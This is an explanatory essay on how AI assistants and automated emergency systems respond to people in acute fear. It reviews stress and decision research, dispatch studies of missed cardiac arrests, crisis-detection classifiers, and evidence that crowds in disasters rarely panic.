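# How AI systems should act toward people in acute fear or panic

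## What acute fear does to thinking and action

People in acute fear now type to chat assistants, reach automated voices on emergency lines and, mostly in trials, follow robots out of buildings. How these systems should act toward them is partly a practical question and partly an ethical one. An assistant ordinarily helps by giving information, setting out the options and leaving the choice to the person. This depends on the person being able to weigh reasons and alternatives before acting. Fear reduces that ability, and a frightened person may have only seconds to act. The system then has to decide how much to say, how firmly to direct the person, and when to bring in another person. Evidence from crisis psychology, emergency dispatch, crisis lines and evacuation research bears on these decisions. Recent tests of AI models are also relevant, although most of those tests concern suicide and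 self-harm and apply only partly to other kinds of fear.

In experiments, fear impairs thinking less severely and less consistently than implied by the common belief that frightened people cannot think at all. However, the experimental conditions were much milder than a fire or a collapse.

### Fear, panic and crisis

Acute fear is intense fear of a present or imminent threat, and it lasts minutes to hours. The threat may be real, like smoke in a stairwell, or the person may be mistaken, as when they take a harmless symptom for a heart attack. Either way, the fear affects what the person can do.

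A panic attack is a sudden surge of fear with strong physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart, breathlessness or tingling hands. It peaks within minutes and can occur without any outside danger. The symptoms can themselves become what the person fears, because someone who has never had an attack may well think they are dying.

Mass panic is the supposed tendency of crowds in danger to flee selfishly and without reason. Disaster researchers have rarely observed it. In everyday speech, "panic" can also mean strong fear. For *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, Massazza, Brewin and Joffe (2020) interviewed 104 survivors of the earthquakes that struck central Italy in 2016 and 2017. They counted "panic" only where a survivor used the word. Seventeen per cent did, while 70% described fear for their own safety.

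A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person's wish to die has grown strong enough that they may soon act on it. Fear can be part of it, but despair, shame or numbness often dominate, and the crisis can last for days. The person is at risk from their own next act, so a helper tries to slow them down, whereas someone in a burning building needs to act fast and a helper tries to speed them up. Doing well with suicidal users therefore doesn't show that a system can help someone escape a fire.

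Three invented cases show how much the demands on a helper can vary.

In Case A, a caller rings the emergency number from the kitchen floor, beside a husband who has collapsed and is not responding. The call-taker, or dispatcher, answers the call, questions the caller and gives instructions. The threat is real, there is very little time to act, and the right course of action is fairly clear. The call-taker needs the caller to cooperate, which means doing what someone asks while still able to object, ask questions or stop. The caller is afraid for someone else, which is common. Among the Italian survivors, fear for others (78%) came up more often than fear for oneself.

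In Case B, a person alone at night has a racing heart, believes they are dying, and writes this to a chat assistant. The cause may be a panic attack or a heart problem. De-escalation, which means speaking and acting in ways meant to lower a person's arousal so that they can think and act, would help with a panic attack but could waste time if the problem is their heart.

In Case C, a man posing as a police officer has phoned someone and said that criminals are about to empty their account, so they must move their savings at once. The person asks an assistant how to make the transfer. This looks like a routine banking question, and the person's fear may not show in it. The threat the caller describes is false, but the transfer itself would put the savings in danger. The risk here is over-compliance, which means following an instruction that the person would reject if able to think it over.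 The caller's method is manipulation on almost any definition. The term covers influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness in their judgement, although philosophers dispute its exact limits.

### What threat changes, step by step

Acute fear first changes the body and the senses. *Freeze for action* (Roelofs, 2017) reviews the sequence. The amygdala, a deep brain structure central to defensive behaviour, sends signals to the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Both branches of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart and other organs, then become active at the same time. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, while the parasympathetic branch slows the heart and restrains movement. Adrenaline and noradrenaline rise quickly, and cortisol rises later because its release takes a longer chain of hormones.

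Vision changes too. Roelofs describes an experiment by Lojowska and colleagues in which one cue warned participants of a possible mild electric shock and another meant they were safe. Participants then judged whether a striped patch leaned left or right. Under threat, they did better with broad stripes and worse with fine ones. The more a participant's heart slowed, the greater the gain on the broad stripes. Judging stripes is quite different from reading a phone, but the result is a reason to avoid small print for anything urgent.

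Attention then narrows. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) describes the most widely held theory, which is that stress shifts a limited supply of mental control toward whatever bears on the threat, leaving less for other uses. Psychologists call these other uses executive functions and usually name three. Working memory keeps information in mind and updates it, as when a caller remembers a street address while answering a question about breathing. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to drop one rule or line of thought and take up another. Inhibition includes both holding back an action one is about to take and ignoring what is irrelevant.

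The last step is choosing an action. A person can choose an action for what it will achieve now, which is goal-directed, or repeat out of habit what has worked in similar surroundings. In a separate article on everyday decisions, Shields et al. (2016) cite work by Schwabe and Wolf in which stress increased habitual behaviour and reduced goal-directed action. This finding is well known but less secure than its reputation suggests, because *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) cites a recent replication that found no increase in habitual behaviour.

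In *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues (2017) propose that stress changes behavior along a gradient, and they doubt that people switch between two separate systems. Some stress is necessary before a person will act and put effort into a problem. Past a certain level, resources shift toward automatic responses, with fight and flight at the far end. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the measurements better than the idea that reason simply shuts off.

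### How large the effects are

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies, with 2,486 participants in total, that compared performance after a stressor with performance in a calm condition. They expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means stress made performance worse.

| Function | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
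|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Holding back a ready action | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |
| Ignoring irrelevant information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |

These are small effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.20 places the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the calm group, where people can still deliberate, and −0.30 places them at about the 38th. The figure for flexibility comes from only six studies with 280 participants, and its interval nearly reaches zero.

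The effect depended on how heavily a task loaded working memory, which matters more than the averages for anyone giving instructions. The effect was −0.30 under a heavy load, such as comparing each item in a running series with the one three or more places back. Under a lighter load it was −0.05, too small to distinguish from no effect.

Harsher stressors also impaired working memory more. Shields and colleagues graded stressors from 0, for those such as upsetting videos, to 4, for those such as ninety minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Each step up the scale was associated with 0.13 more impairment. For the best-controlled studies at high load, their model gives an effect of −0.52, which would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile, substantially impaired but well short of incapacitated.

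In these studies, working memory was more impaired when the gap between stressor and test was longer. The trend was no longer statistically supported when the researchers allowed for how well each study had controlled for confounds. It therefore deserves little weight on its own, but it does count against assuming that a person thinks clearly again as soon as the danger has passed.

Cortisol alone does not account for the pattern. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which people took cortisol without any stressor. The overall effect on executive functions in those experiments was close to zero (0.03, versus −0.15 for stress). Working memory was also no more impaired in studies with larger cortisol rises.

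The two results on inhibition are the least secure in the table. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper, Dang (2017) objected to how Shields and colleagues had sorted the tasks. Four studies had used a test in which people respond to most digits but withhold their response to one. Shields and colleagues had classed it as a test of ignoring irrelevant information, but Dang thought it plainly tested holding back a response. When he moved those studies to that category, the apparent benefit of stress shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29. Dang also removed several tasks that he thought did not measure inhibition, such as repeating a string of items in the order given.

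Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the sorting. He pointed out that scores on the disputed test correlate with scores on tests of sustained attention, but not with scores on classic tests of holding back. He added that stress had affected the disputed test (−0.29) much as it affected other attention tasks, and unlike the holding-back tasks (+0.30). This second argument is weaker because it uses the effect of stress to decide which tasks belong in each category, when the effect of stress on each category is what is in question. Shields still agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition remains an open question.

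The dispute is somewhat relevant to Case C, where the person's savings may depend on stopping an act that is nearly complete. Nobody can say with confidence whether fear makes stopping easier or harder. In Dang's reanalysis, stress made no detectable difference (−0.06) in the five studies that asked people to repeat a sequence as they had heard it. He suggested that stress may impair people's ability to rearrange information but not their ability to simply store it. Five small studies cannot establish that, but it is consistent with the finding on load.

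### Decisions, and the effect of a deadline

Laboratory tests of memory do not directly measure decision-making, and the evidence on decisions is more mixed. In a meta-analysis of stress and choice under uncertainty, summarised by Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues, stress had a significant effect only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy. One explanation is that stress draws people toward large immediate rewards and away from thoughts of loss. Another is that people under stress choose unsystematically, before considering all the options.

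If the first explanation held generally, stressed people should also prefer a small sum now to a larger one later. Forbes and colleagues looked for this across 11 studies and found no consistent effect (−0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20), though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in some settings. An earlier meta-analysis had reported a moderate-to-large effect, but it combined experiments with questionnaires about stressful lives. The newer result weakens the simple claim that fear makes people choose whatever reward comes soonest.

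There is even evidence that acute stress can briefly help people switch between tasks. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, Morava, Tari and colleagues (2023) put 40 adults aged 19 to 30 through the Trier Social Stress Test, the standard laboratory stressor. Participants gave a job-interview speech to unfamiliar judges, in front of a camera they believed was recording, and then counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13. Before and after, they did an eye-movement task in which they looked toward a target on two trials, away from it on the next two, and so on. People are normally a few milliseconds slower to look toward the target when they have just been looking away from it. This delay disappeared right after the stress test, although the researchers had expected it to grow, and returned after about twenty more minutes of exercise or rest.

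Every participant took the stress test, so there was no calm group to show how people would have done on a second attempt without it. The improvement on the second attempt disappeared on the third, which is evidence against practice alone as the explanation. Morava and colleagues also cite an experiment with a control group, in which people who had taken the same stress test were less likely to keep using an outdated card-sorting rule. Because these results conflict with six other studies, the effect on flexibility is less certain than the effect on working memory at high load.

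Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. *How does stress affect decision making?* (Open Forum, 2026), the researchers' own account of one experiment, describes 42 participants who each made 72 decisions about whether any combination of items for a bag would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Stress alone made little or no difference to the quality of their answers. But on the roughly one-third of decisions where participants had run out of time, average quality fell by five percentage points under stress. Where a workable combination existed, correct answers fell from 83% to 57%, not much better than guessing. People looked at more of the items but more briefly, and they more often concluded that no solution existed.

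The researchers had not planned that comparison. The preprint abstract of the same experiment, *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, instead emphasizes a link between worse decisions and higher cortisol. The combination of stress and a deadline is therefore only a promising lead. It matters here because acute fear nearly always comes with a deadline, whether real, as in Case A, or invented by a fraudster, as in Case C.

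Deadlines also change how much the wording of a choice matters. People tend to play safe when a choice is described in terms of gains and to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports that under time pressure this tendency grew stronger and people searched less of the information in front of them. The false police officer uses both effects by threatening an imminent loss and leaving no time to look around. A well-meaning helper can also add to the pressure. In a route-planning experiment, *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, messages that emphasized urgency raised the stress people reported, whereas the amount of time they actually had made no significant difference.

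### Being unable to move

Some frightened people do nothing, and a helper who mistakes this for refusal or calm will choose the wrong next step. Two different states can cause this inaction.

Freezing is an alert stillness early in the response to threat, in which the body prepares to act. Roelofs describes it as a brake on a motor system that is already running. The heart slows, the muscles stay tense and the senses are sharp. Animals freeze when a predator is some distance away, but they freeze more briefly and flee more often when they can see a way out. In people, researchers study freezing by measuring heart rate and how much a person sways while standing on a platform. In one experiment under threat of shock, participants' hearts slowed more and they moved less when they could prepare a response, which is consistent with freezing serving action. Roelofs gives the example of a Dutch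 police officer who froze for a moment when a man attacked her with a knife in her station in 2007, and then shot him.

Tonic immobility is involuntary paralysis that occurs late in the fear response, when escape seems impossible. In animals, it typically begins when the predator makes physical contact and freezing, fleeing and fighting are no longer useful. The animal becomes unresponsive and its blood pressure drops. The other bodily signs are poorly understood, and studies disagree on whether the heart speeds up or slows down. A person who is freezing can probably take in an instruction and may be about to move, but a person in tonic immobility may be unable to respond to any instruction.

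The best account of how this feels in a real disaster comes from Massazza and colleagues, who asked the Italian earthquake survivors to describe what they had felt, thought and done in their most distressing moments, without suggesting any particular reaction. Thirty-seven per cent said they had been physically unable to move. They described blocked or heavy legs and a body that did not respond, and one man said a leg felt as if it weighed 200 kilograms. The immobility usually lasted seconds, less often minutes. It ended when the shaking or the intense emotion did, or, often, when somebody nearby urged them to act. A few people had kept still on purpose, and some found that the pause had helped them understand what was happening.

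These episodes were not classified in the interviews as freezing or tonic immobility, and some could be either. Interviewees recalled that another person's voice often ended them, which is encouraging for anyone who can help only by speaking. But this evidence relies on memory, and nobody compared people who had heard a voice with people who had not.

Immobility was one of many reactions, and each survivor described 21 different ones on average. In the interviews, 63% described confusion and 46% described not knowing what to do. Yet 72% also described actions with a clear goal, 64% had tried to help others, and 32% said they had kept a clear head or their self-control. The same people often reacted differently at different moments. One young woman recalled being confused for about a second, then setting herself three priorities and working through them. Others went from thinking clearly to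 being confused, or alternated between the two, and a minority stayed confused for days. A third reported an urge to flee, and some of those who ran took the stairs without checking that the stairs were still intact. In an earlier study of 125 disaster survivors that Massazza and colleagues review, about half said they had acted calmly and rationally and about half on instinct.

These figures may be inaccurate because the interviews took place fifteen to twenty months after the earthquakes, and people's memories of their own conduct change. The interviewers did not ask about specific reactions, so the percentages include only the reactions people thought to mention and are probably too low. They also cover several kinds of situation, from the shock itself to the recognition of bodies, so they do not measure the share of people who are unable to move at any one moment.

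### Why laboratory stress is a weak stand-in for mortal fear

The experiments measure performance well but fear poorly. Ethics committees do not let researchers convince people that they are about to die, so most studies have participants hold a hand in ice water or give a speech to stony-faced judges, which threatens their pride. Only a few studies use harsher stressors, such as hypothermia or mock captivity, so there is little data at the severe end of the scale. A trend fitted mostly to mild stressors is a poor guide to the effects of much more severe ones.

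Another weakness is that many experiments test people after the stressor has ended. Forbes and colleagues excluded studies that measured choices during the stressor and studies that induced anxiety by threat of shock. Their null result therefore applies to choices made after the stressor, but the caller in Case A has to think while the threat is in the room.

The usual stressor is also unrelated to the task. A participant worries about the judges and then sorts cards, whereas in an emergency the task is to deal with the threat itself. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, attributes the mixed findings on threat and complex decisions partly to such indirect and incidental manipulations, and built a virtual world in which the danger is tied to the decisions themselves. The mismatch could bias the results in either direction. If fear pulls attention toward the threat, it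 may hurt card-sorting but help someone find the exit.

Stress also differs from fear. On average, fear and anxiety make people more cautious in risky choices, whereas researchers have often linked general stress to more risk-taking. Caution does not protect the person in Case C, because the fraudster has presented the transfer as the careful choice. The studies' participants are also mostly healthy and often young. Shields and colleagues included only studies of people without a known psychiatric disorder, which leaves out many people who have panic attacks.

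The survivors' accounts have the opposite problem, because the fear was real but nobody tested memory or judgement while it lasted. No study here tested these abilities during real fear. For working memory, the severity trend suggests that laboratory studies understate the harm. For most other abilities, it is not known whether they understate or overstate it.

### Degree, duration and task

Fear therefore impairs most people's ability to deliberate to some degree rather than removing it entirely. The impairment ranges from a slight handicap in the laboratory to the survivors who reported having no thoughts at all. Its duration also varies, since immobility mostly passes within seconds while confusion can outlast the danger. It also depends on the task. A person who could not compare three escape routes may be quite able to repeat a short sentence, answer yes or no, or say that they do not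 want to do something. A system will override people who could have objected if it treats fear as total incapacity, and will give them too many options if it ignores their fear.

The following advice on speaking to a person in acute fear is inferred from memory tests and interviews, and needs checking against trials of actual instructions. The number of things the person must keep in mind at once probably matters most, because fear impaired working memory at high load but hardly at all at lower load. Making one request at a time, and waiting until it is finished before making the next, keeps the load down and spares the person from switching between tasks. Each request should be short enough to repeat back, since the ability to store information seems to hold up better than the ability to rearrange it. Conditions and exceptions ("unless", "but if") require rearranging, so they are better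 left out until they apply.

People under time pressure look at less of what is in front of them, so they are likely to miss points that come late in a message. In Case A, the message should start with what to do, and the reasons can follow while the caller is doing it. In Case B, it should start with whatever best helps to tell a panic attack from a failing heart, before explaining what panic is.

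Case C calls for a different order because the deadline is false. Even if the response lists the transfer steps correctly, the warning about fraud has to come first, because it is the one fact that could change the decision and a frightened reader is least likely to reach the end. Nothing bad happens if the money stays where it is for another hour, so the person, unlike the caller in Case A, also has time to let the fear ease before deciding.

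## Recognising fear and the danger behind it

A helper has to judge both how frightened a person is and how dangerous their situation is, because the fear affects how to speak to them and the danger determines what has to happen and how soon. How frightened someone sounds can mislead a helper about the danger, since a screaming caller may be safe and a polite one may be in an emergency.

*Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller et al., 2015) analysed recordings of 21 calls in Copenhagen about people whose hearts had stopped. In 13 of them, the dispatcher had missed the cardiac arrest. One of these callers worked in a nursing home and reported, in a relaxed conversation between colleagues, that a resident was "fairly unconscious" and breathing now and then. The dispatcher declared the matter settled and ended the call without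 suggesting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving until help arrives. Another caller was the wife of a 94-year-old man. Asked whether he was breathing, she answered "Yes, I hope" in a trembling voice. She then said she had to go, and hung up while the dispatcher was telling her to look at his face. The ambulance went without lights or siren. Neither dispatcher had found out whether the patient was breathing normally, though one caller was calm and the other was losing control.

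Fear can also exceed the danger. If the person in Case B is having a panic attack, they may be as frightened as the caller in Case A but in no physical danger. In Case C the danger is real, but the fear may not show.

### Scoring a caller's distress

Emergency services have a five-level scale for the caller's state, the Emotional Content and Cooperation Score, which Clawson and Sinclair described in 2001. Level 1 is normal conversational speech. Callers at levels 2 and 3 are anxious or upset but still cooperate. Callers at level 4 do not cooperate or listen, and they yell. Callers at level 5 are hysterical and beyond control.

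The scale combines emotion and cooperation in one score, although they can vary separately. One caller may sob throughout and still do everything the dispatcher asks, while another may refuse in a calm voice. The wife in the Copenhagen call answered one question with a trembling voice and refused the next one loudly and firmly, so her score would depend on when someone rated her.

Raters also find the levels hard to tell apart. For *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023) had five trained listeners without a medical background rate recorded cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen. The listeners disagreed too much on the five levels, so the researchers cut the scale to two, "emotionally stressed" and "not emotionally stressed". Agreement on 16 randomly chosen calls then reached a kappa of 0.72.

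Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. For example, if two raters each labelled a third of callers as stressed, they would agree on about 56% of calls by chance. A kappa of 0.72 would then mean they agreed on about 88%. By convention this is substantial agreement, but it is based on only 16 calls, and the listeners worked from recordings with no patient waiting.

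A drawback of the simpler scale is its very broad upper category, which includes anyone who voiced worry about the patient and fear of the outcome. Of the 655 callers in the study, 211 (32%) fell into it. Of these, 62% were crying, 38% were screaming, and 49% were not paying attention because of their distress. Inattention matters most to someone who has to give instructions, but the label "stressed" doesn't show whether a caller is paying attention. An AI system would probably do better to track whether the person is answering its questions than to estimate how upset they are.

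### Distressed callers, calm callers and missed arrests

A caller's high distress can be a sign that a patient is critically ill. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. One, by Chien and colleagues, examined 424 calls from Taiwan and found that dispatchers recognised the arrest most often when the caller scored 4 or 5 for distress. Two other studies in the review reported that callers convey a patient's critical condition through their emotion.

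The Taiwanese study doesn't show that a screaming caller is probably reporting a cardiac arrest. All its calls concerned real arrests, so it measured how often dispatchers recognised them, not how often extreme distress has a lesser cause. The link between distress and recognition is also inconsistent. In the Copenhagen calls, dispatchers took a median of 73 seconds to recognise the arrest with a stressed caller and 74 seconds with any other. However, Tuffley and colleagues included only arrests that the dispatcher recognised, and they grouped mildly worried callers with hysterical ones, which could have hidden an effect limited to the most extreme callers. Other studies in the review found that a caller's emotion left dispatchers uncertain.

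The evidence about calm callers is more troubling for an automated system, because Kirby and colleagues found that callers were generally calm and cooperative, even with a dying person beside them. One French study in their review concluded that a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher. Part of the reason is that many calm callers are healthcare professionals. In Copenhagen, professionals made up a third of calm callers but only 2% of stressed ones. A Finnish study in the review found that dispatchers were less likely to follow their protocol with professional callers, and less likely to recognise the cardiac arrest. In Copenhagen, 86% of the stressed callers were relatives of the patient, compared with 41% of the others. Distress therefore depends on the caller's relationship to the patient as well as on the patient's condition.

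Dispatch services deal with this by asking every caller about a few observable facts, however the caller sounds. The two main questions are whether the patient is awake and whether they are breathing normally. The word "normally" is essential because a person whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for a while, and callers often report these gasps as breathing. This misunderstanding is one of the most common reasons for missed cardiac arrests in the studies that Kirby and colleagues reviewed. Some services ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly, or they time the breaths over ten seconds, and both methods improved recognition. Dispatchers recognised the arrest later when they followed up the caller's own description of the problem before asking about breathing and consciousness.

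A chat assistant is especially prone to that last error because it normally starts with whatever the user raises. In Case A, when a caller opens with "he has diabetes, could it be his sugar?", the assistant needs to ask about breathing before it says anything about diabetes.

### Panic attack or heart attack

In Case B the person is clearly afraid, but the danger is unknown. Panic attacks and heart attacks can both cause chest pain, breathlessness, sweating, nausea, dizziness and a fear of death. Britain's National Health Service lists a feeling of anxiety similar to a panic attack among the symptoms of a heart attack. Other possible causes of these symptoms include an abnormal heart rhythm, asthma and a blood clot in the lung. Hospitals tell these conditions apart with a heart tracing and blood tests, sometimes repeated over hours. A chat assistant cannot run these tests or see whether the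 person is grey or sweating. It has only a description from someone whose fear may be impairing their judgement.

The assistant should first ask the question most likely to change the next step, which is whether the person has pain, pressure or tightness in the chest, particularly if it spreads to the arm, jaw, neck or back. It should then ask about fainting and severe difficulty breathing. Questions about known heart disease, what the person was doing when the symptoms started, and whether a doctor has examined them for the same symptoms before are also useful, but they can wait.

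Some answers are stronger evidence than others. Chest pressure that spreads to an arm is enough to justify calling an ambulance. A heart attack is less likely without chest pain, but still possible. Women, older people and people with diabetes are more likely to have one with little or no chest pain. A history of panic attacks makes another one more likely, but people who have panic attacks also have heart attacks, and a system that relies on the history will miss those heart attacks.

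When the cause is in doubt, emergency guidance is to act on the more dangerous possibility. The National Health Service tells anyone who suspects a heart attack to call an ambulance immediately, without waiting to be sure. The European Resuscitation Council's guidelines, which Kirby and colleagues cite, likewise advise people to assume cardiac arrest when someone is unresponsive and their breathing is absent or abnormal. If an ambulance crew finds a panic attack, the crew has lost some time and the patient has had a frightening night and a heart tracing, whereas a person who does breathing exercises through a heart attack may lose heart muscle or die. An AI system can help the person calm down while advising them to call, but this help should not replace or delay the call.

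This guidance applies when the symptoms fit a heart attack and nothing the person has said explains them. It does not justify sending everyone who mentions a fast heartbeat to hospital. For example, someone who writes that their heart is racing, as it always does before exams, has described a familiar and harmless pattern.

### What text leaves out

The Copenhagen listeners judged distress largely by panting, an altered tone of voice, crying and screaming, none of which a chat assistant can hear. In writing, the wife's answer, "Yes, I hope", looks almost like a confirmation, but the dispatcher could tell from the tremble in her voice how little to rely on it.

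Typing errors are a poor sign of fear. Verily, a health technology company, built a set of 1,800 simulated messages to resemble real texting, and 57% of the crisis messages contained errors in spelling, grammar or punctuation, compared with 55% of the ordinary ones. Pauses are ambiguous too. Someone who stops replying may have frozen, collapsed, gone to unlock the door for the ambulance or fallen asleep.

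People in distress may also use metaphor or deliberately obscure what they mean because of stigma, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of how people use conversational AI in mental health crises. One user of a mental health app invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, black meant intense thoughts and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not react.

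Voice systems recover some of the missing signals by estimating emotion from pitch, loudness and pace, but they also make errors. Developers often train them on recordings of actors, whose fear is easier to hear than most people's. Breathlessness can come from fear, but also from smoke, a failing heart or the effort of giving chest compressions. Loudness varies between people and between languages. Human listeners supply the training labels, and the Copenhagen raters could not agree on five levels of distress even after being trained. A model cannot reliably learn distinctions from labels that are inconsistent. Even if a system identified the caller's emotion perfectly, it still would not know what danger the caller was in.

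### What current classifiers catch

Most deployed systems look for particular kinds of crisis in text, mostly suicide and self-harm. Two measures of how well these classifiers work are sensitivity, the share of true cases they flag, and specificity, the share of other cases they do not flag.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared Verily's filter with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. It tested them on 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm that NVIDIA had collected. It then projected how many alarms would be correct if only 0.5% of messages came from people in crisis.

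| Filter | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms if 0.5% are crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3% |
| OpenAI | Verily's | 41.9% | 99.9% | 68% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's | 75.9% | 75.6% | 2% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's | 90.7% | 88.6% | 4% |

Verily's filter looks nearly perfect on Verily's messages, but 91% of the crisis messages in that set stated the risk outright. On the other set, its specificity fell, and the projected share of its alarms that were true fell from 38% to 3%. OpenAI's filter had low sensitivity partly because OpenAI did not design it for every category in the test, but it also missed about a third of the messages about suicide.

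Verily's filter looks for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence toward others. It has no category for panic attacks, medical emergencies, fires or fraud, so its high scores don't measure whether it would detect Cases A, B or C.

Evidence from real conversations is rarer. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 20,000 conversations on Ash, a mental health app whose maker employs several of the researchers. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the model had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, plus five in which the clinicians found neither. With only six cases to go on, the share of such conversations that the model catches could be as low as 54%.

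The larger audit shows the value of a second layer of detection. Clinicians confirmed that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of them, the chat model had detected the risk on its own and given crisis resources. In one of the other three, the user had written only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session.

An AI system can recognise some dangers only by reading several messages together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to a later one, so that the system can read a seemingly harmless request alongside an earlier warning sign. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Earlier context matters in the same way in Case C, where a question about a transfer takes on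 a different meaning if the user mentioned a call from the police ten minutes before, but OpenAI does not report testing the method on fraud.

### How common crises are, and why most alarms are false

Using chatbots for emotional support is common, but these conversations are still a small part of the total. According to Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health purposes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are emotional in nature, a category that includes advice and companionship.

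Crises are much rarer. The newest published figures for a general assistant come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appear in 0.05% of messages, and signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. It gives no figure for panic attacks, medical emergencies or people in immediate physical danger, so nobody outside the companies knows how often these come up in conversations with chat assistants.

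A detector's alarms are more often false when emergencies are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is a true emergency, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 emergencies and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 conversations. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be right. On an emergency line where one call in three was a true emergency, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

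An alarm in ordinary chat is therefore a weak reason for drastic steps such as sending the police to someone's home or alerting their family. With the numbers above, ten out of eleven of these interventions would reach people who were not in an emergency. Human review helps. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional OpenAI feature that alerts a friend or relative and relies on trained reviewers as well as automatic detection. But review takes time, and there are few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

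The assistant can check faster by asking the person. Suppose it asks all 1,094 people one direct question, and the answers correctly identify 90% of the true emergencies and 95% of the false alarms. About 86 true emergencies and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real. The question delays the 999 people who were never in danger by a few seconds. It would also wrongly clear nine or ten real emergencies, so after a reassuring answer the assistant should treat an emergency as less likely but stay alert for one, and it should not treat silence as reassurance.

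Asking first makes sense only when the next step has serious downsides or is hard to undo. Telling someone how to call an ambulance has little downside and leaves the decision with them, so an AI system should not wait for a better estimate before doing it. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 also does not apply to a person who has just written that their husband has collapsed and will not wake up, because that message is strong evidence. In Case C, asking "Has anyone contacted you and told you to move this money?" could reveal a danger that no measure of emotion would detect.

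## When frightened people follow instructions, refuse them or follow too readily

When a helper tells a frightened person what to do, the person may do it, fail to do it, or do it when they should have refused. Crowds in danger mostly remain manageable, but emergency planners have often worried that people will not follow instructions, because of an old belief that danger makes them unmanageable. On emergency calls, people who do not act usually have a more ordinary reason than defiance. Following too readily is a particular risk with AI systems, because people may assume that a machine knows more than it does.

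### Crowds in danger

*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) draws on several decades of research, including case studies and earlier reviews which found that panic was rare and that survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly helped one another. The paper sets this research against the theory of mass panic, which holds that selfish flight spreads because people in a crowd infect one another with fear. People often kept to ordinary manners too. In the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, they gave the elderly and infirm more help than the able-bodied. In a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men. In some evacuations, however, people looked after themselves and failed to coordinate.

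Part of the disagreement is about what counts as panic. Running from a fire is sensible, and someone who runs the wrong way may not have been able to tell. Drury and colleagues argue that observers often apply the word afterwards, because the evacuation went badly. This is a fair objection to the old theory, but it also makes the newer claim harder to test. If flight is panic only when it is unreasonable, and nobody can say what was reasonable at the time, panic will look rare in almost any disaster. The evidence that people help one another doesn't depend on this definition, so it is the stronger argument.

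Drury and colleagues explain the helping by social identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group. In their account, strangers in danger realize that they share a fate, begin to see themselves as one group, and then expect support from one another and give it. In interviews with 21 survivors of disasters such as the Hillsborough stadium crush and the Bradford stadium fire, most of those who identified strongly with the people around them said they had helped, compared with a minority of the others. In a survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile, a sense of common fate predicted identification with other survivors, and identification predicted helping. Common fate had no direct link to helping, as one would expect if identity is the step in between.

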